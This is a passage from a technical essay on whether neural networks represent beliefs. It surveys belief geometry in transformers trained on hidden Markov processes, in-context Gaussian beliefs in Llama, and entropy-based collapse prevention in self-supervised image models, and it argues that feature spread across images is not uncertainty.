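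The experiment can't show that the von Mises–Fisher shape is right, because none of the versions used a different distribution over directions and the data contain only labels, not the directions themselves. The permitted concentrations run from 1 to 200. With 128 coordinates, these correspond to mean resultant lengths between 0.008 and 0.73, so even the upper limit does not represent a very certain belief.

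### Beliefs about hidden states

The best evidence that networks hold beliefs comes from *transformers* (the type of network behind modern language models) trained to predict the next symbol in a sequence. In the simplest experiments, a *hidden Markov process* generates the sequence. Its hidden state jumps at random between a few possibilities, and at each step the process emits a symbol with probabilities that depend on the state.

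Anyone who knows the process can calculate the correct belief. Suppose there are three states, initially equally probable, and the first symbol has probability 0.8 under state A and 0.1 under each of B and C. Conditioning on that symbol gives probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. If the state then stays the same with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves to one of the other two with equal probability, the belief before the next symbol is 0.73, 0.135 and 0.135. Every such belief is a point in a triangle, with certainty about one state at each corner and equal probabilities at the centre.

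A Gaussian does not apply here because the states have no positions to average. Any belief over three states is a maximum-entropy belief if all three probabilities are constrained, but the triviality objection applies again because those constraints leave only one possible distribution.

In 2024 Adam Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of this kind and showed that a linear formula could recover the correct belief from the activations. According to *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), the same geometry appears in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time. The paper also interprets the transformer's attention as moving information within the space of beliefs.

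Real data have many hidden causes at once, and a joint belief about all of them becomes very large. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) merged the outputs of five hidden processes into one stream with a vocabulary of 433 symbols. Nothing in the data marked the symbols as combinations. A joint belief about the five processes needs 242 numbers, while separate beliefs need only 10 in total. During training, the number of dimensions that accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the activations fell to about 10, whereas a joint representation would have needed 135. This network's activations had only 120 dimensions, but networks with 480, enough for a joint representation, gave similar results.

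Keeping a separate belief about each process loses no information when the processes are independent given the symbols seen. Shai and colleagues also made data in which the processes were dependent even given those symbols. Early in training, the transformers still kept separate beliefs, which reduced their accuracy, and only later added dimensions to capture the dependence.

The network's initial treatment of the processes as independent is the closest the measurements come to showing a tendency toward maximum entropy. Given a separate belief about each process, the joint belief with the most entropy is the one that makes them independent. But the network starts with this representation because it takes fewer resources or is easier to find, and moves away from it when that lowers the training loss.

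Whether anything similar happens in natural language is harder to test, because nobody knows the correct belief. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) gets round this by adding a hidden variable to otherwise ordinary text generated by Gemma, an existing language model. At every token, roughly a word or part of one, Jerpelea nudged Gemma's activations in one of eight unrelated directions. The direction followed a hidden Markov process arranged in a ring, staying the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moving to a neighbour. Jerpelea then trained a transformer with 110 million parameters from scratch on about 102 million tokens of this text, and compared its activations with the belief of an ideal observer that knew both the ring and Gemma's probabilities.

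| Reader of the text | Variation in the ideal belief recovered | Correct guesses of the hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | 100% | 76% |
| Transformer trained on the ring | 49% | 58% |
| Transformer trained on random jumps between the eight directions | 41% | 52% |

A transformer trained on text without any nudging recovered little of the ideal belief. The second transformer in the table did nearly as well as the first, so most of the recovered belief comes from recognising the eight directions, and knowing the ring adds only a little. These two transformers performed identically on the part of each document before the first jump, where knowing the ring cannot help, which suggests that the small gap between them comes from knowing how the state moves.

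Recovering half of the variation is modest, but each token carried only 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence about the variable. The correct belief can have two peaks, unlike a von Mises distribution, because the eight directions on the ring are unrelated and a token can favour two on opposite sides. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) extends the search to large pretrained models, where no ideal belief is available for comparison, and proposes a test to separate real beliefs from patterns that look like them.

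#### A Gaussian belief learned from a prompt

In one case, a language model does hold a Gaussian belief. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2, a small open model, prompts made of whole numbers drawn from a Gaussian. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that Gaussian. Changing the mean moved the model's activations along one curve, and changing the standard deviation moved them along another. Simple classifiers identified which of nine means was used with 87 per cent accuracy in the earliest layer and 99 per cent in the last.

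The bell shape came from the prompt, so the experiment shows that the model can copy a Gaussian. It doesn't show that the model would use one when given only a mean and a variance.

The belief also updates differently from the standard update rules. Sarfati and colleagues gave Llama 1,000 numbers with mean 300 and standard deviation 100, then switched the mean to 700. The model's mean soon settled near 700, while its standard deviation jumped and took about 300 tokens to return to 100. A learner that matched the mean and variance of the whole prompt would have a mean of only 336 after 100 new numbers. One that conditioned with a fixed noise level could not become less certain. Llama discounts old evidence and widens its belief when the evidence conflicts, which is sensible for a source that can change.

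The distributions along the shortest Fisher–Rao path between the two Gaussians also widen, reaching a standard deviation of 173 at the midpoint. But any learner unsure whether the source had changed would widen its belief too, so the widening is weak evidence that the model follows such paths.

### Features pushed towards a maximum-entropy shape

Maximum entropy plays a more direct role in training image models, through the distribution of their features. In *self-supervised* learning, a network is given two altered versions of the same unlabelled image, such as two crops, and learns to produce similar features for both. It could do this perfectly by collapsing, which means giving every image the same features, so the training loss needs a second term that keeps the features spread out.

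LeJEPA, a 2025 method by Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun, pushes a network's features towards a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction. It projects the features onto many random lines and penalises any difference between each projection and a one-dimensional Gaussian. If the projections onto all lines are Gaussian, so is the whole distribution.

*Self-Supervised Collapse Prevention with Score-Based Entropy Maximization* (Kappiyath, Sreelatha and colleagues, 2026) raises the entropy of a network's features without a fixed target. A small extra network estimates the direction in which the features become more densely packed, and training moves each feature the opposite way. A constraint stops the features from growing and determines the shape they tend towards. A fixed total variance gives a Gaussian. If every feature vector must have the same length, the features tend towards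 a uniform distribution over a sphere. If each image must receive one of K codes, all the codes become equally common.

The usual test trains a simple classifier on the finished features. These are its accuracies on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, with results comparable only within a column:

| Method | 100 classes | 1,000 classes, ResNet-50 | 1,000 classes, ViT-L |
|---|---|---|---|
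| VICReg (constrains variances and covariances only) | 84.18% | 68.02% | not tested |
| LeJEPA's Gaussian target | 84.80% | 66.42% | 75.32% |
| Sparse maximum-entropy target (Kuang and colleagues) | 85.08% | not tested | not tested |
| Score-based entropy (Kappiyath and colleagues) | not tested | 67.92% | 75.57% |

ResNet-50 and ViT-L are two standard network designs. The differences are small, and the ranking changes between columns. VICReg, which does not target a particular distribution shape, beats the Gaussian target in the middle column. A ResNet-50 trained without a spreading term collapsed, so the features need to be kept spread out, but the exact shape of their distribution seems to matter little. With the target of Kuang and colleagues, a network with only 1 per cent of its features nonzero still reached 82.72 per cent in the first column, although its features were extremely far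 from Gaussian.

### Why the spread of features is not a belief

In *Dissipative Learning*, Caraffa interprets two self-supervised methods as holding different kinds of beliefs, with LeJEPA holding Gaussian beliefs with a mean and a precision, and DINO holding von Mises beliefs with a direction and a concentration. If this is right, networks that work well already hold the beliefs that Caraffa's theory assumes.

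The reading is wrong because LeJEPA's Gaussian describes how features vary across many images, not the network's belief about one image. For any one image, the network computes a single set of features with no spread. Similarly, if a robot records its position once a minute for a year, the record can be spread over all eight metres of the corridor even if the robot always knew its position to within ten centimetres.

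A wide spread of features across images goes with more knowledge about the image. Suppose a feature has variance 1 across images and noise with variance 0.01 across different crops of the same image. If both distributions are Gaussian, the feature carries ½ ln(1/0.01) = 2.30 nats of information about which image it came from. If the network collapses and only the noise remains, the feature carries none. Kappiyath and colleagues derive their training objective from this relationship, maximising the entropy of the features and the agreement between crops to increase the information that two views of an image share.

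Treating the spread of features across images as uncertainty therefore ranks networks in the wrong order. Caraffa describes LeJEPA's Gaussian penalty as preventing overconfidence, in which the precision becomes infinite. But a network whose features barely vary across images has collapsed and can't tell one image from another. Similarly, features spread evenly over a sphere would be a von Mises–Fisher belief with κ = 0, which means complete ignorance, yet networks trained towards that target classify images well.

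Another problem with the von Mises reading of DINO is that it gives a sharp photograph the same concentration as one too blurred to recognise. DINO trains one network to match a "teacher", whose weights are a slowly moving average of the first network's. Caraffa takes the momentum of this average, about 0.99, to imply a concentration of about 100, presumably because the average covers roughly the last 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 training steps. That is a length of time, so it doesn't measure uncertainty about a particular image.

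To express uncertainty about an input, a network needs an output that varies with that input, such as the standard deviation from a prediction head or the concentration in SphUnc. The hidden-state experiments meet this requirement differently, by comparing the activations after each sequence with the correct belief for that sequence.
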